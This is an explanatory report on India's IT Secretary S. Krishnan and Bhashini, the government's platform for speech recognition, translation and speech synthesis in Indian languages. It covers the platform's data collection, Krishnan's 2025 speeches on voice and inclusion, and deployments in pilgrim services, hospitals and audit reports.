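# S. Krishnan on Bhashini and AI for Indian languages

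## Krishnan's office and how Bhashini works

S. Krishnan is the most senior civil servant at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The ministry is responsible for Bhashini, a public platform that supplies other digital services with speech recognition (speech to text), translation and speech synthesis (text to speech) in Indian languages. Together, these tools let someone who reads no English, or who does not read at all, ask a government service a question aloud and hear the answer in a language they know. The policy goal is linguistic inclusion, meaning that people can use digital services in the language they are most comfortable with.

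Krishnan has publicly argued for voice as a way to use such services, but his remarks that mention Bhashini by name are brief. Most official statements about how the platform works come from Amitabh Nag, the chief executive of the division that runs it, or from ministry releases that name no official, rather than from Krishnan.

### The Secretary and the minister

A Secretary in the Indian government is a career official, not a politician. Krishnan belongs to the Indian Administrative Service, which fills many senior posts in the central and state governments. He became Secretary of MeitY on 11 September 2023, after posts in the state of Tamil Nadu, the central government and the International Monetary Fund, according to *S. Krishnan*, a profile in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. He still held the office on 4 December 2026, when the news agency IANS reported his call for Indian-made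 robotics in *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge*.

Krishnan's minister is Ashwini Vaishnaw. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Government of India (Transaction of Business) Rules, 1961* set out how they divide their powers. Under Rule 3, the minister is in charge of all the ministry's business and either handles it personally or directs how officials handle it. Rule 11 makes the Secretary the administrative head, responsible for the proper conduct of that business. According to the Department of Legal Affairs' account of officials' duties, a Secretary is also the minister's principal adviser on policy and the ministry's chief accounting authority, who answers for its spending.

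So Vaishnaw decides the policy on a national translation platform. Krishnan advises him, runs the staff who carry out the decision, and settles matters the minister's directions leave to officials. Under the same rules, the ministry needs the Finance Ministry's agreement before it orders spending outside the approved budget, and investment proposals above 1,000 crore rupees (10 billion rupees) go to a committee of the Cabinet. A speech by Krishnan is good evidence of what the ministry intends, but it does not commit funds.

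### India's languages in figures

India's constitution lists 22 languages, known as scheduled languages, in its Eighth Schedule. The 2011 census counted 99 others, along with thousands of mother tongues and tribal languages, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence for Culture and Languages*, a government release of 9 February 2026. Kotak IISc AI-ML Centre's *Towards transforming the Indian language technology ecosystem* summarises a 2024 lecture by Mitesh Khapra, who heads AI4Bharat, a language-technology laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. Citing the 2011 census, Khapra said that two Indians picked at random have only a 36% chance of being able to talk to each other.

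English does not fill the gap. About 128.5 million people, roughly 10% of the population, spoke it in 2011, according to census figures in The History of English, a reference website. Ideas for India's *Does it pay to speak English in India* reports that in a 2005 household survey, one in five adults spoke at least a little English, but only 4% said they could converse fluently.

Those figures concern speaking, and reading is harder to measure. The closest measure is newspaper readership. According to ThePrint, the Indian Readership Survey for 2017 found that 28 million people, or about 2% of the population, read English-language newspapers. That surely undercounts people who can read English, since many of them never read newspapers. ThePrint also cited an estimate by KPMG and Google that 175 million Indians used the internet in English in 2016. This is more than the census's count of English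 speakers five years earlier, so perhaps many people use English websites without claiming to speak the language. Even by the highest of these figures, most Indians cannot use a service that exists only in English.

### Origins, structure and coverage

Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched Bhashini in Gandhinagar, Gujarat, in 2022 as part of the National Language Translation Mission. The Press Information Bureau's August factsheet, *BHASHINI* (2022), described the platform as an "orchestrator" that would bring the work of government, universities and companies into one open repository. An older programme, Technology Development for Indian Languages, had already produced shared datasets, standards and early translation systems.

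The Digital India BHASHINI Division, which Nag heads, runs the platform. Swarajya's *How India Is Using AI to Build the Internet for Local Languages* explained that the division is an independent business division of the Digital India Corporation, which Krishnan's ministry, MeitY, set up. Its stated objectives include a long-term strategy for the adoption of Indian-language technology, support for research, and implementation of the mission's data policy (Digital India BHASHINI Division, 2024).

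Research institutes build the models. Bhashini's guide for programmers, *Overall Understanding of the API Calls*, names the IITs, the institutes of information technology and CDAC, a state computing research centre. One such university group, AI4Bharat, built the first speech recognition model to cover all 22 scheduled languages, according to the Kotak IISc AI-ML Centre. Several institutes may offer models for the same job, such as recognising spoken Hindi, so each model has its own identifier.

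According to the Press Information Bureau, Bhashini supported voice in 22 languages and text in 36 in February 2026, and held more than 350 models and datasets. If the 36 text languages include all 22 scheduled languages, at most 14 can be English or any of the 99 non-scheduled languages. A separate government platform, Adi Vaani, has begun to cover a few tribal languages, including Bhili, Mundari and Gondi.

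Officials measure use in inferences, each of which is one run of a model on one piece of input. The National e-Governance Division (2025), another arm of MeitY, gave the total as 3 billion in August 2025. The February 2026 release put it at over 4 billion. By 1 December 2026 it had passed 11 billion, according to a ministry statement reported in IANS's *India's BHASHINI gains global recognition through UNDP Atlas of Innovation listing* (2026). If the three totals use the same definition, the platform ran about a billion inferences in the six months to February and around 7 billion in the ten months after that. One conversation can use several inferences, and the totals include runs that produce wrong answers.

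### A farmer's question, step by step

Suppose a farmer in Goa calls a telephone helpline and asks in Konkani, the state's language, for the last day to apply for a subsidy. Speech recognition turns the recording into Konkani text. A translation model turns that text into English, because the department keeps its records in English. The helpline's own software searches those records and finds the date. A translation model puts the answer into Konkani, and speech synthesis reads it out.

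The example is invented, but it reflects a real language problem. Goa's information technology minister, Rohan Khaunte, said in July 2026 that the office that prepares the official Konkani gazette uploads departmental notifications in English. He said the aim was a system in which farmers receive government information directly in Konkani (The Goan, *Goa launches BHASHINI workshop to boost Konkani AI, voice-based citizen services*, 2026).

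The programmer who builds the helpline uses Bhashini by sending it requests over the internet. The Bhashini guide describes three. An optional search request finds a suitable "pipeline", a set of language tasks that the platform can run in a given order. Some pipelines suit medicine better and others agriculture. A configuration request then specifies the tasks, and the reply supplies an internet address and a key that identifies the helpline. Finally, a compute request sends the farmer's recording to that address and gets the output back. Under the guide's terms, this access is for trials only, and anyone who wants to run a live service or charge users must ask about a paid plan.

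The platform accepts six kinds of compute request, according to Bhashini's *Pipeline Compute Call*: recognition alone, translation alone, synthesis alone, recognition followed by translation, translation followed by synthesis, and all three in a row. The full sequence suits an interpreter between two speakers, but the helpline has to look something up partway through, so it would make two requests. The first would recognize and translate the farmer's question, and the second would translate the answer and synthesize it as speech. The helpline is responsible for the search in between, so the farmer can get a wrong date even when every Bhashini model has worked perfectly.

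Each step works on what the previous step produced, and mistakes carry forward. Take some purely illustrative figures. If recognition, translation and lookup each go right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three go right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73%. Add the translation back and the speech synthesis, at 90% each, and the figure falls to about 59%. For the whole chain of five to succeed nine times in ten, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

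Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A strong accent or an unusual dialect may cause speech recognition to fail, and the garbled text may then cause translation to fail too. If all the failures fell on the same questions, the chain would still succeed 90% of the time overall, but that average would hide the fact that the same group of speakers had nearly all the failures. Some errors also matter more than others. A search may still work with a misspelt word, but a farmer given a wrong date in fluent Konkani has no reason to doubt it.

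Vocabulary can also break the chain. In *AI for India* (2026), a feature in IIT Madras's science magazine Shaastra, a community coordinator named Chameli recalled trying to translate "gein", a Ho word for a kind of forest mushroom. Ho is a tribal language of Jharkhand, and no translation model could supply the Hindi word. Ho speakers also borrow words from Hindi, Odia and Sadri, and software that expects one language at a time may handle this mixing poorly.

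### Where the data come from

Models learn from digital text and recorded speech, and many Indian languages had hardly any. Specialists call these low-resource languages. Making the material by hand is expensive. Khapra estimated, as the Kotak IISc AI-ML Centre reported, that a million sentences in each of the 22 scheduled languages would cost 990 million rupees, at 15 words a sentence and 3 rupees a word. The approach that had worked for English was to gather a large amount of messy text from the web and add a small, clean set made by people. That helps much less for languages with little text on the web.

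Nag described how Bhashini got around this at a conference in New Delhi on 3 December 2026. "We had pictures, and we had people going to the field," Nag said, in IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026). Speakers talked about the pictures, and their recorded and translated words became the base for a first model.

Shaastra described the method in more detail. Companies such as Karya and Megdap recruit freelancers through charities, self-help groups and district officers. A freelancer looks at a photograph of a local bridge, temple or river and describes it aloud, and the companies pass the transcribed speech to Bhashini, AI4Bharat and others. Project Vaani, a collection effort at the Indian Institute of Science, used up to 2,000 pictures in each of 160 districts. Its leader, Prasanta Ghosh, prefers pictures to written sentences because reading aloud requires literacy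 and a prepared text reduces the differences in speech between districts. He collects by district instead of by language because people do not always name their own speech as a linguist would. An Angika speaker, for example, may report speaking Maithili, which has more prestige.

Bhashini's second source is volunteers, who contribute through its website Bhasha Daan ("language donation"). The Press Information Bureau's factsheet lists four tasks: typing out a recording, reading sentences aloud, translating a text, and labelling an image or typing the words in it. Volunteers can also check one another's work. By late August 2022 they had met 31.3% of the target for typing out recordings but only 17.1% of the target for donated voices. Ghosh's objection applies to the reading task, because people who cannot read are among those who would gain most from a voice service, and their speech will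 be missing from the recordings it collects.

Nag said in December that states were running their own campaigns, some paid and some unpaid. Nag thinks the way to keep contributors interested is to build something useful early, such as a telephone service or a job search in the local language, and collect more data once people see the benefit. IANS reported that Nag considered the voluntary campaigns fairly successful, but it gave no figures.

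Goa, the current example, signed an agreement with the Bhashini division to develop a conversational large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, for Konkani. *State launches 'Data Daan' drive to refine Konkani AI model* (Patnaik, 2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 the state had begun a pilot campaign called Data Daan, which asks Konkani-speaking residents, language experts and cultural organisations to contribute material and check it. Konkani is better placed than many languages because it is a scheduled language and the Central Institute of Indian Languages had already released collections of Konkani text and speech, according to Herald Goa's *CIIL, Goa have inked MoU to promote Konkani, other languages*. A non-scheduled language without a state government's support would have a harder time.

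With so many contributors collecting data, they need common practices. The division addressed this in January 2026 at Samudaye ("community"), a New Delhi workshop held with the non-profit Wadhwani AI. The Press Information Bureau's *BHASHINI Samudaye* (2026) reported sessions on data quality and responsible collection, and a call for organisations to become data partners under Bhashini's standards. It also announced a support team, backed by the Gates Foundation and run by the group CivicDataLab, to find datasets and prepare them for use. The release quotes Nag and a MeitY scientist, Tarun Pandey, but not Krishnan.

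Nag spoke there of "shared value and responsibility". The release gives no rules on pay, consent or ownership, which contributors would most need to know. Six months later, Manu Chopra, Karya's co-founder and one of the workshop's speakers, raised with Shaastra the worry that communities could supply the data while "someone else makes all the money".

### The IndiaAI Mission

MeitY also oversees the IndiaAI Mission, which supports computing power, datasets, AI models, skills and applications across India. The models include foundation models, which are large systems trained on broad data so that developers can adapt them to many tasks. Indian officials often call them "foundational models". Bhashini has the narrower job of supplying language services that other software can use. The Mission's chief operating officer, Kavita Bhatia, attended the signing of Goa's agreement with the Bhashini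 division, according to the Government of Goa's *AI For Governance and Social Impact*. The two programmes overlap most in their work on data. Bhasha Daan contributions go into AIKosh, the national repository of AI training data, according to Apolitical's *India using AI to make government services available in 22 languages*. The support team announced in January prepares datasets for both AIKosh and Bhashini.

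## Two speeches of 2025 on voice, language and inclusion

Krishnan set out his views on language technology most fully in two New Delhi speeches in 2025. On 28 March he spoke mainly about people the internet leaves out. On 25 July he argued for voice as a way to reach them, and said India would share its AI models with other developing countries.

### Universal Acceptance Day, 28 March

Universal acceptance means that software accepts every valid web and email address, whatever its script or length. Much software still does not. A shopkeeper may have an email address in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and receive messages there. But a bank's sign-up form will reject that address as a typing error if the programmer assumed that addresses contain only English letters. Each form, browser and mail program has to change separately, so registering more addresses in Indian scripts does not solve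 the problem.

The National Internet Exchange of India (NIXI), a non-profit company under MeitY that runs the .in domain, organised the event. UNESCO and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses worldwide, supported it. Krishnan gave the keynote and was also NIXI's chairman, according to Outlook India's *NIXI Successfully Concludes UA Day 2025, Connecting The Unconnected* (2025), so he was speaking partly for his own organisation.

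Rediff's *Technology Inclusion* (2025) reported that Krishnan named language, region, age and education as barriers to technology, and said they had been less of a concern in the internet's early days. He offered web addresses in Indian scripts and Bhashini as remedies. "Through Bhashini, we enable seamless translation across multiple languages," he said, so that people can use services in the language they choose. The word "seamless" fits the aim better than the system, which is a chain of models where errors from one carry into the next.

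Krishnan also said that the future lay in voice, according to Outlook Business' *Digital Services In Indian Languages Essential To Combat Cyber Frauds*. This was a slightly odd point for the occasion, since someone who talks to a phone may never type a web address in any script. He had raised both subjects at the previous year's event, on 21 March 2024, when he called universal acceptance a necessity and spoke of people using voice with their devices (Lokmat Times, *MeitY/NIXI successfully unveils BhashaNet portal at Universal Acceptance Day event*, 2024). The two policies mostly help different people, because universal acceptance is for those who read and write an Indian language, while voice matters most to those who read none.

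### Bhashantara, 25 July

Bhashantara is a language-technology conference of the Federation of Indian Chambers of Commerce and Industry (FICCI), a business association. Krishnan gave the keynote at its opening session. Nag spoke in the afternoon on the future of voice, according to IT Voice's *Multilingual Internet and Bhashantara 2025* (2025).

Krishnan cited two translation programmes, and reports disagree about the name of the second. Outlook Business' *People’s Preference for Voice Communication to Shape Future Govt Digital Strategies* called it Anuvaad, while the organiser's release, FICCI's *We are open to sharing our AI models with the Global South* (2025), and IANS's *India open to share AI models with Global South* (2025) called it Anuvadini. Anuvaad is Bhashini's web service for translating text, according to a January 2025 paper from the Press Information Bureau (PIB). Anuvadini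 is a separate platform that belongs to the All India Council for Technical Education, as PIB explained in 2026. The council has used it to translate university course books, according to the Ministry of Education's *STEPS TO INTEGRATE TECHNOLOGY INTO THE NEW EDUCATION SYSTEM* (2024).

Krishnan probably meant Anuvadini, since Anuvaad is part of Bhashini, which he also named. The names became even easier to confuse in September 2026, when the Bhashini division and India's national auditor launched "CAG-BHASHINI Anuvaad", a tool for translating audit reports, as IANS reported in *Govt launches AI-enabled document translation solution* (2026).

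### From voice to inclusion

Krishnan's argument for voice starts from his claim that most Indians would rather speak than write, which The Week reported in *India ready share AI models with Global South IT Secretary S Krishnan* (2025). When people speak, they use the language they are most comfortable in. A voice service therefore has to handle that language, and giving someone a phone and a connection is not enough to include them. Outlook Business quoted his conclusion that true inclusion will come only when people can use technology in their own languages and "in culturally relevant ways".

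Reports of the speech cite no survey for the first claim. The claim is plausible in a country where many people read with difficulty, but the preference surely depends on the task. Asking for a deadline aloud is much easier than comparing three insurance policies by ear, and few people would want to say a bank password on a crowded bus. The second claim also has exceptions, because some people switch to a more prestigious language when they talk to officials.

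The step from speech to language is the strongest part of the argument, but it also means that voice, while removing the need to read, increases the number of kinds of speech the government has to collect and test. Written Hindi can serve people who speak many different varieties at home, provided they learned to read it at school, but speech recognition has to handle the varieties themselves.

Krishnan said in July 2025 that nearly a billion Indians had access to digital technology. In March 2024 he had put the number of internet users at about 800 million. India had 954.4 million internet subscribers that month, 398.35 million of them rural, according to figures in Outlook Business. Subscriber counts can include the same person twice, so "nearly a billion" may be closer to the number of connections than the number of people.

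Krishnan then said, in Outlook Business's paraphrase, that genuine digital transformation requires technology to embrace the languages of the most marginalised tribal communities, linguistic minorities and small population groups. A platform could cover the dozen largest languages, reach most of the population and still fail to meet that standard. It is a sensible standard for a public body to adopt, since companies have a commercial reason to serve Hindi speakers and very little reason to serve speakers of Ho.

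Bhashini does not yet pass that test. In July 2026 it supported 23 Indian languages in voice, one more than in February, and 35 international languages, according to Informatics' *International eGov Update July 2026* (2026). If the voice total includes all 22 scheduled languages, at most one non-scheduled Indian language has voice support. The platform can handle at most 14 non-scheduled Indian languages in text, fewer than half as many as the international languages. This imbalance is partly understandable, because others have already collected plenty of data for large foreign languages.

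Other public projects, such as the tribal-language platform Adi Vaani, fill part of the gap. Project Vaani's *Capturing the language landscape for an inclusive digital India* reports that the project has gathered about 31,000 hours of speech, roughly a fifth of its 150,000-hour target. Its district-by-district recordings should help with dialects, which, according to FICCI, Krishnan also stressed in his speech.

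### Protection from fraud

At the March event, Krishnan gave a less familiar reason for offering services in regional languages, which was to reduce cybercrime. He said much cybercrime is "nothing but a confidence trick" that relies on information asymmetry, where one side knows something the other does not. In his view, the only way to close that gap is to give people information "in a language that they clearly understand" (Rediff has the fullest quotation).

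Someone who cannot read a bank's English warning about sharing passwords is easier to rob, and translating the warning helps. But a Tamil speaker can understand everything said by a man who poses as a police officer and demands payment in fluent Tamil, and still not know that he is lying. Con artists need a shared language to win trust, and they can use translation and speech synthesis as easily as a ministry can. Tools that make more languages available online may well widen the pool of possible victims.

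Even people fluent in English struggle with the legal jargon in a website's terms and conditions, Krishnan said, according to Outlook Business. His example shows another limit of translation, because an accurate Marathi version would still contain the jargon. The terms need to be written plainly first and then translated.

A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. If a bank's helpline answers in Tamil, a Tamil speaker who has just had a frightening call can ring and check. Reports of the speech contain no figures on fraud by language, so they don't show whether this happens often enough to reduce losses. A bank could test this by introducing regional-language warnings and helplines in some districts before others and comparing the losses.

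### Friction and culture

At Bhashantara, Krishnan said that technology that lets people communicate without friction could add a great deal of value to the economy and would remove "a huge wastage". The Week reported no figure for either. He may have had in mind losses such as a day's wages given up for a trip to a government office, or a fee to a middleman who fills in an English form.

Against those savings stand the costs of mistakes. Suppose a call to a voice service saves *s* rupees when the answer is right, and costs *c* rupees when the answer is wrong and the caller acts on it. If the chance of such a wrong answer is *p*, the average gain per call is

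(1 − *p*)*s* − *pc*,

which is positive only when *p* is less than *s*/(*s* + *c*). Take an invented case in which the call saves a 300-rupee trip, but a wrong date costs the caller a subsidy worth 5,700 rupees. The service then does more good than harm only if fewer than 5% of its answers mislead. Failures that the caller notices cost much less, because the caller can try again or make the trip after all. So the size of the economic gain depends on accuracy as much as on the number of calls, and a count of calls alone cannot establish it.

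Ajay Data, who chairs FICCI's committee on the multilingual internet, made a commercial version of the argument. He pointed to more than 6 billion people worldwide whose primary language is not English, and to 19,500 languages and dialects in India. These figures are a reason to expect a large market, but they don't measure its size. The first includes everyone who speaks English well as a second language, and the second is far above the census count of 121 languages.

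Krishnan argued that India should stay open to foreign influence but make sure that "local languages don't get swamped". Outlook Business reported that he also saw inclusion as more than a matter of cultural pride, because it brings everyday benefits to people who are not comfortable with English.

Translation can help a language survive or weaken it. A young Konkani speaker who can deal with the state, the bank and the phone company in Konkani has one less reason to give it up. But if officials keep writing in English and machines produce the Konkani version, Konkani becomes a language for receiving information that someone else composed. Original material matters more for a language's survival. India's government is digitising Ayurvedic medical texts and historical manuscripts, according to FICCI, but old manuscripts do little for a tribal language with no written literature.

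### The offer to the Global South

Krishnan told the Bhashantara audience that if language technology works in India, it can work "practically anywhere else in the world". The claim has some merit, because India has many scripts, many low-resource languages and many people who cannot read, and those problems recur across Africa and Asia. Field methods such as recording people as they describe pictures should transfer well.

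Models transfer less easily. A speech recogniser trained on Konkani won't work for a Wolof speaker in Senegal until someone records Wolof. India also has advantages that many countries lack, including several research institutes able to build models and a central government willing to pay them. Finished Indian models do not give developing countries affordable computing or reliable datasets in their own languages, which Massally, a United Nations Development Programme official interviewed in Open Magazine's *Could Bhashini AI Be India’s Big Global Moment*, ranked as their first and second needs.

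India's offer to share its models depended on its first having enough computing power and good enough models. Krishnan recounted a conversation in which a UN Under-Secretary-General asked whether India would then share them with the Global South, meaning the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. He said India had declared itself open to this and that it was "something that we will do". The Week reported no date, no list of models and no threshold for "adequate capacity". FICCI, the organiser, described India in its release as a potential alternative to other AI ecosystems, but did not quote Krishnan as saying so.

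The clearest follow-up has been with Nepal. In June 2026 the Bhashini division signed an agreement with Kathmandu University to develop Nepali datasets and tools for speech and translation. The partners also planned pilot projects and training, according to Informatics. Prokerala's *BHASHINI's open DPI can transform digital access for millions across South Asia* (2026) quoted Nag, not Krishnan, on building multilingual AI "for the Global South". Prokerala's *India, Nepal deepen collaboration on multilingual language AI at Bhashini Sangam workshop* (2026) reported on 1 September that the Bhashini team had demonstrated its tools at a workshop in Kathmandu, where Nag spoke of building with speakers of Nepali, Newari and Maithili.

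This is real cooperation, and it fits what Massally described because it starts with data. But it is an easy test of "anywhere else", because Nepali and Maithili are both scheduled languages in India and Indian institutes already had reason to work on them. Newari is not a scheduled language, so progress on it would be stronger evidence.

Other activity has had less to do with the original offer. In October 2026 Bhashini provided real-time translation at a course for civil servants from several countries in Mussoorie, in northern India, according to Odisha Diary's *Bhashini’s Voice Beyond Borders* (2026). The visitors used an Indian service, but this did not give their governments a model to run at home. The same month, India took part as one of ten pilot countries in an AI programme of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Prokerala's *India partners as pilot country with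 ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) described India's contribution as its experience with shared computing, open datasets and public digital infrastructure. That event was co-organised by the Department of Telecommunications, which is outside Krishnan's ministry.

The AI summit that India hosted in February 2026 showed that demand exists. Lokmat Times' *Global South cooperation takes centre stage at India AI impact summit 2026* (2026) reported that one foreign delegate spoke of using Indian datasets and a Ugandan official of learning from India's approach to governance. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that month that cooperation among developing countries was not yet fit for the AI era. It called for more targeted projects, and the Nepal agreement is at least targeted.

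### What industry asked for

Harsh Dhand, who leads Google's research and AI partnerships in the Asia-Pacific region and co-chairs the FICCI committee, made three requests of the government at Bhashantara. He asked it to open the historical archives of Prasar Bharati, the public broadcaster, and its radio service All India Radio. He asked it to broaden "Make in India", the government's slogan for domestic production, to "Made in India by India for India". He also wanted research bodies to work together and stop duplicating effort. According to FICCI, he said that industry should in return contribute access to technology, seed funding for start-ups and universities, and training.

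The archive request is the easiest to follow up. Radio archives hold years of clear speech in many languages, often with scripts that researchers can match to the sound. AI4Bharat did this with All India Radio news bulletins to create Shrutilipi, a dataset of more than 6,400 hours in 12 languages, with support from Bhashini and MeitY. AIKosh lists it under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit, which makes it one of the more practical resources India shares with other countries.

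Access to the rest of the archive is less settled. Sultan (2025), in *Prasar Bharati to monetise TV, radio archives*, reported that in October 2025 Prasar Bharati was finalising a policy to earn money from its television and radio archives while widening access to them. Chougule, in the undated article *Doordarshan, AIR, PIB, and National Archives Open Their Vast Collections*, described an announcement of free or low-cost access for researchers, creators and the public. The price matters because a university group working on a small language cannot pay what Google can.

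AIKosh, the national data repository, now includes *Hindi News Broadcast*, an 8-gigabyte collection of public radio audio from September 2025. The entry gives no licence, and one recent month of Hindi falls far short of the historical archive that Dhand requested. News bulletins are also limited as training data because professional announcers read them from a script in standard speech, so they teach a model little about how a farmer asks a question over a bad telephone line.

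## Bhashini in government services

The 2025 Maha Kumbh, a Hindu festival held every 12 years, was a hard test for Bhashini because pilgrims asked unscripted questions in many accents. The deployment is also Bhashini's best documented, because the minister answered questions about it in parliament and the makers of the festival's chatbot wrote about what went wrong.

### The Maha Kumbh

The festival ran from 13 January to 26 February in Prayagraj, northern India. Pilgrims could ask questions in English, Hindi and nine other Indian languages through a chatbot, Kumbh Sah'AI'yak, on WhatsApp or the festival's website and app. Bhashini supplied the translation and speech. *Kumbh Sah'AI'yak* (Bagga and Gupta, 2025) described how the consultancy Samagra and its partners built the service.

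The builders wrote a library of questions and answers totalling more than 600,000 words and had a language model compose replies from the relevant entries, without a person checking each reply. They also gave Bhashini more than 500 festival names to leave untranslated, so that "Shahi Snan", a ritual bath, would not reach the English-language search as "Royal Bath". Corrected pronunciations for 250 words improved the spoken answers.

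These fixes did not make speech recognition reliable. According to Bagga and Gupta, it had trouble with accents and often produced wrong transcriptions, which led to wrong answers. They gave no error rate. They also found that restricting the chatbot strictly to its library left some answers incomplete, while giving it more freedom raised the risk of misinformation.

More than 300,000 people used the chatbot, about one for every 2,000 of the festival's over 650 million visitors. English and Hindi were the most used languages, followed by Gujarati. Hindi is the main language of Prayagraj, so many users could have asked local people for help in Hindi instead.

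Other Bhashini tools served the police and the lost-and-found desks. In *Multilingual Accessibility During Mahakumbh* (2025), a written answer to parliament from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology dated 4 April 2025, Vaishnaw described a police app for more than 50,000 personnel and lost-and-found announcements, each in over 20 languages. Police also used Bhashini's conversation feature on an emergency helpline.

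Vaishnaw reported more than 1.5 million language "transactions" at the festival, including 350,000 transliterations (rewriting words in another script), 300,000 pieces of synthesised speech and 200,000 text translations. He did not itemise the remaining 650,000 or so, and he gave no figures for belongings returned, emergency calls resolved or money spent.

### Hospitals

At the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) in New Delhi, doctors dictate outpatient prescriptions and Bhashini turns their speech into text in the hospital's electronic records. After a pilot in neurology and neurosurgery, AIIMS began extending the tool to the whole institute in November 2026, according to webindia123's *BHASHINIs voice prescription tool moves from pilot to wider rollout* (2026). Vivek Tandon, the professor in charge of the institute's computer facility, cited "positive feedback from doctors".

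Doctors at JIPMER, a public medical institute in Puducherry, dictate case histories, inpatient notes and discharge instructions in English or any Indian language the system supports. Anand A, a doctor there, said the institute wanted to reduce the documentation burden. The Army's medical service has a similar dictation system, Dhanwantri. webindia123 gave no error rates or time savings for these systems.

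AIIMS has also demonstrated a more ambitious use, in which Bhashini's speech tools help a doctor and a patient who speak different languages talk to each other. Prokerala's *BHASHINI showcases multilingual AI healthcare solutions* (2026) reported the demonstration at a health technology summit in New Delhi in November but gave no results from patients.

Dictation is safer than translation. A doctor who dictates a prescription in English can read it on the screen and correct it before signing. When a doctor and patient have no common language, neither can check the translation, so a mistake may go unnoticed.

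The news reports do not make clear whether AIIMS and JIPMER require doctors to review the text. That month, India's National Health Authority demonstrated a different AI note-taker, which has no reported link to Bhashini. Doctors approve each record it produces before the record is added to the patient's file (Makhana Mornings' *India’s AI-scribe push needs a test beyond faster notes* (2026)). The authority has an agreement with the Bhashini division on multilingual health platforms, according to Free Press Journal's *AI In Healthcare Must Be Multilingual And Voice-Enabled* (2026), so it could well ask for doctors' approval on those platforms too.

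### Audit reports and assembly debates

Staff of the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), the national auditor, use CAG-BHASHINI Anuvaad to translate audit reports and official papers. When the tool launched in September 2026, IANS reported that the CAG, K. Sanjay Murthy, wanted citizens to be able to read audit findings in languages they understand. IANS did not list the tool's languages.

In its statement, the ministry promised "appropriate human oversight" and a focus on consistent terminology, but did not explain who would check the translations. Terminology matters because translating an auditor's "irregular" payment as "fraudulent" would turn a finding that someone broke a rule into an accusation of a crime.

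The Delhi Legislative Assembly has been clearer about how it will check Bhashini's output. In August 2026 its Speaker, Vijender Gupta, announced a trial of the system's live transcription and translation during debates. Gupta said the Assembly would carefully review the transcripts and the system's performance, and address any problems, according to Prokerala's *Delhi Assembly begins trials of BHASHINI's AI powered live transcription* (2026). If the Assembly publishes that review, other departments will have some evidence to consider before adopting the system.

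### Karnataka's plan

Karnataka, a southern state, is at an earlier stage. On 8 October 2026 its information technology minister, Priyank Kharge, opened a Bhashini workshop for officials and said the state should use the platform to make more than 700 citizen services simpler and more accessible. webindia123's *Karnataka to leverage Bhashini AI to deliver citizen services in local languages* (2026) gave no start date or procedure for checking Bhashini's output.

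Kharge wants the technology to adapt to regional languages and dialects. Most people in Karnataka speak Kannada, but many speak Tamil, Telugu, Marathi, Urdu, Tulu or Beary. Tulu and Beary are not scheduled languages, so Bhashini probably has voice support for at most one of them. Karnataka would therefore be a good place to apply Krishnan's test of whether technology reaches small language groups.

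### The August 2026 statement

In August 2026 the ministry said it was advancing "multilingual, voice-first" AI for public services. A voice-first service is designed to be used mainly by speaking, with typing as the alternative. The statement, reported in IANS's *Govt to develop multilingual AI for citizen-centric governance, public service delivery* (2026), did not quote Krishnan or Nag.

The main news was a statement of intent between the Bhashini division and NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The two plan to translate NITI Aayog's digital services, build voice bots for particular sectors and improve the models' handling of specialised terms. NITI Aayog will also encourage its officials and the public to donate language samples.

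One product, SMRITI, already transcribes meetings, drafts the minutes and translates them. It accompanies a NITI Aayog toolkit that helps local officials use data, and the ministry said that over 4,000 officials had taken part in training for the toolkit. That figure doesn't show how many officials use SMRITI or how accurate its minutes are. NITI Aayog advises government more than it serves the public directly, so citizens may notice little change from this agreement at first.

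### VoicERA

A department that wants a telephone service needs speech recognition, translation, and software to answer the call, find the information and decide what to say next. VoicERA, an open-source package that runs on Bhashini, supplies these parts together. Nag led its launch at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 with the non-profit EkStep Foundation, according to NeGD's *VoicERA Launched on BHASHINI National Infrastructure at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). AI4Bharat was among the partners.

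EkStep Foundation's *The Open Infrastructure* describes VoicERA as a combination of telephone connections, speech models, large language models and tools for building automated agents. A department can choose among several suppliers for each part, so it can, for example, replace a Marathi speech recogniser that works badly and keep the rest of the service.

The ministry said this modular design "eliminates vendor lock-in", meaning dependence on one supplier (News On AIR, *MeitY launches VoicERA at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). That is true only for a department with engineers who can switch suppliers. A small office would probably still depend on whoever set up its system.

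Outsiders can read open code to see how a service works, but they have to test the service to find out how often it misrecognizes speech. VoicERA includes monitoring tools that could help with this. VoicERA also makes it easier to put a language model on a government telephone line. Each department that does so will have to choose, as the chatbot builders did, between incomplete answers and invented ones.

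### Use and benefit

Most official figures for Bhashini measure activity. In January 2025 the Press Information Bureau reported more than 100 million inferences a month and over 100 uses. It put app downloads at over 700,000 in a heading but at more than 500,000 in the sentence below.

About 250,000 people a year were using the option to complain in any of 22 languages on CPGRAMS, the central government's complaints portal. This figure is better evidence than a count of model runs because these people were doing something that mattered to them. However, it does not measure how many of them would have complained anyway in Hindi or English, or how many of their complaints succeeded.

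The government could find out by comparing how often, and how quickly, it resolves complaints in each language. If complaints in Santali took twice as long as similar complaints in Hindi, Santali speakers would have access to the portal but not equal service. The same question arises for e-Shram, the national register of informal workers, which went from four languages to 22 with Bhashini's help. The number of workers who complete a registration they couldn't have completed before matters more than the number of languages on the site.

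For hospital dictation, the obvious measure is the doctor's time, including time spent on corrections. If a prescription takes 90 seconds to type and 30 seconds to dictate, the tool saves time only if the doctor can check and correct the text in less than a minute. Doctors may like a tool that saves no time, perhaps because they can look at the patient while they talk. That would also be a benefit, but a hospital should know whether it is getting that or saving time.

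### What an error costs

If a chatbot sends a pilgrim to the wrong car park, the pilgrim finds out on arrival and can ask a volunteer for help. Errors in medical notes are harder to notice and can last for years. If a doctor dictates "Patient has no history of allergy to penicillin" and the software drops the word "no", the next doctor may avoid the best drug because of an allergy that does not exist. If the software wrongly adds "no" to a note about a real allergy, a doctor may prescribe penicillin, which could kill the patient.

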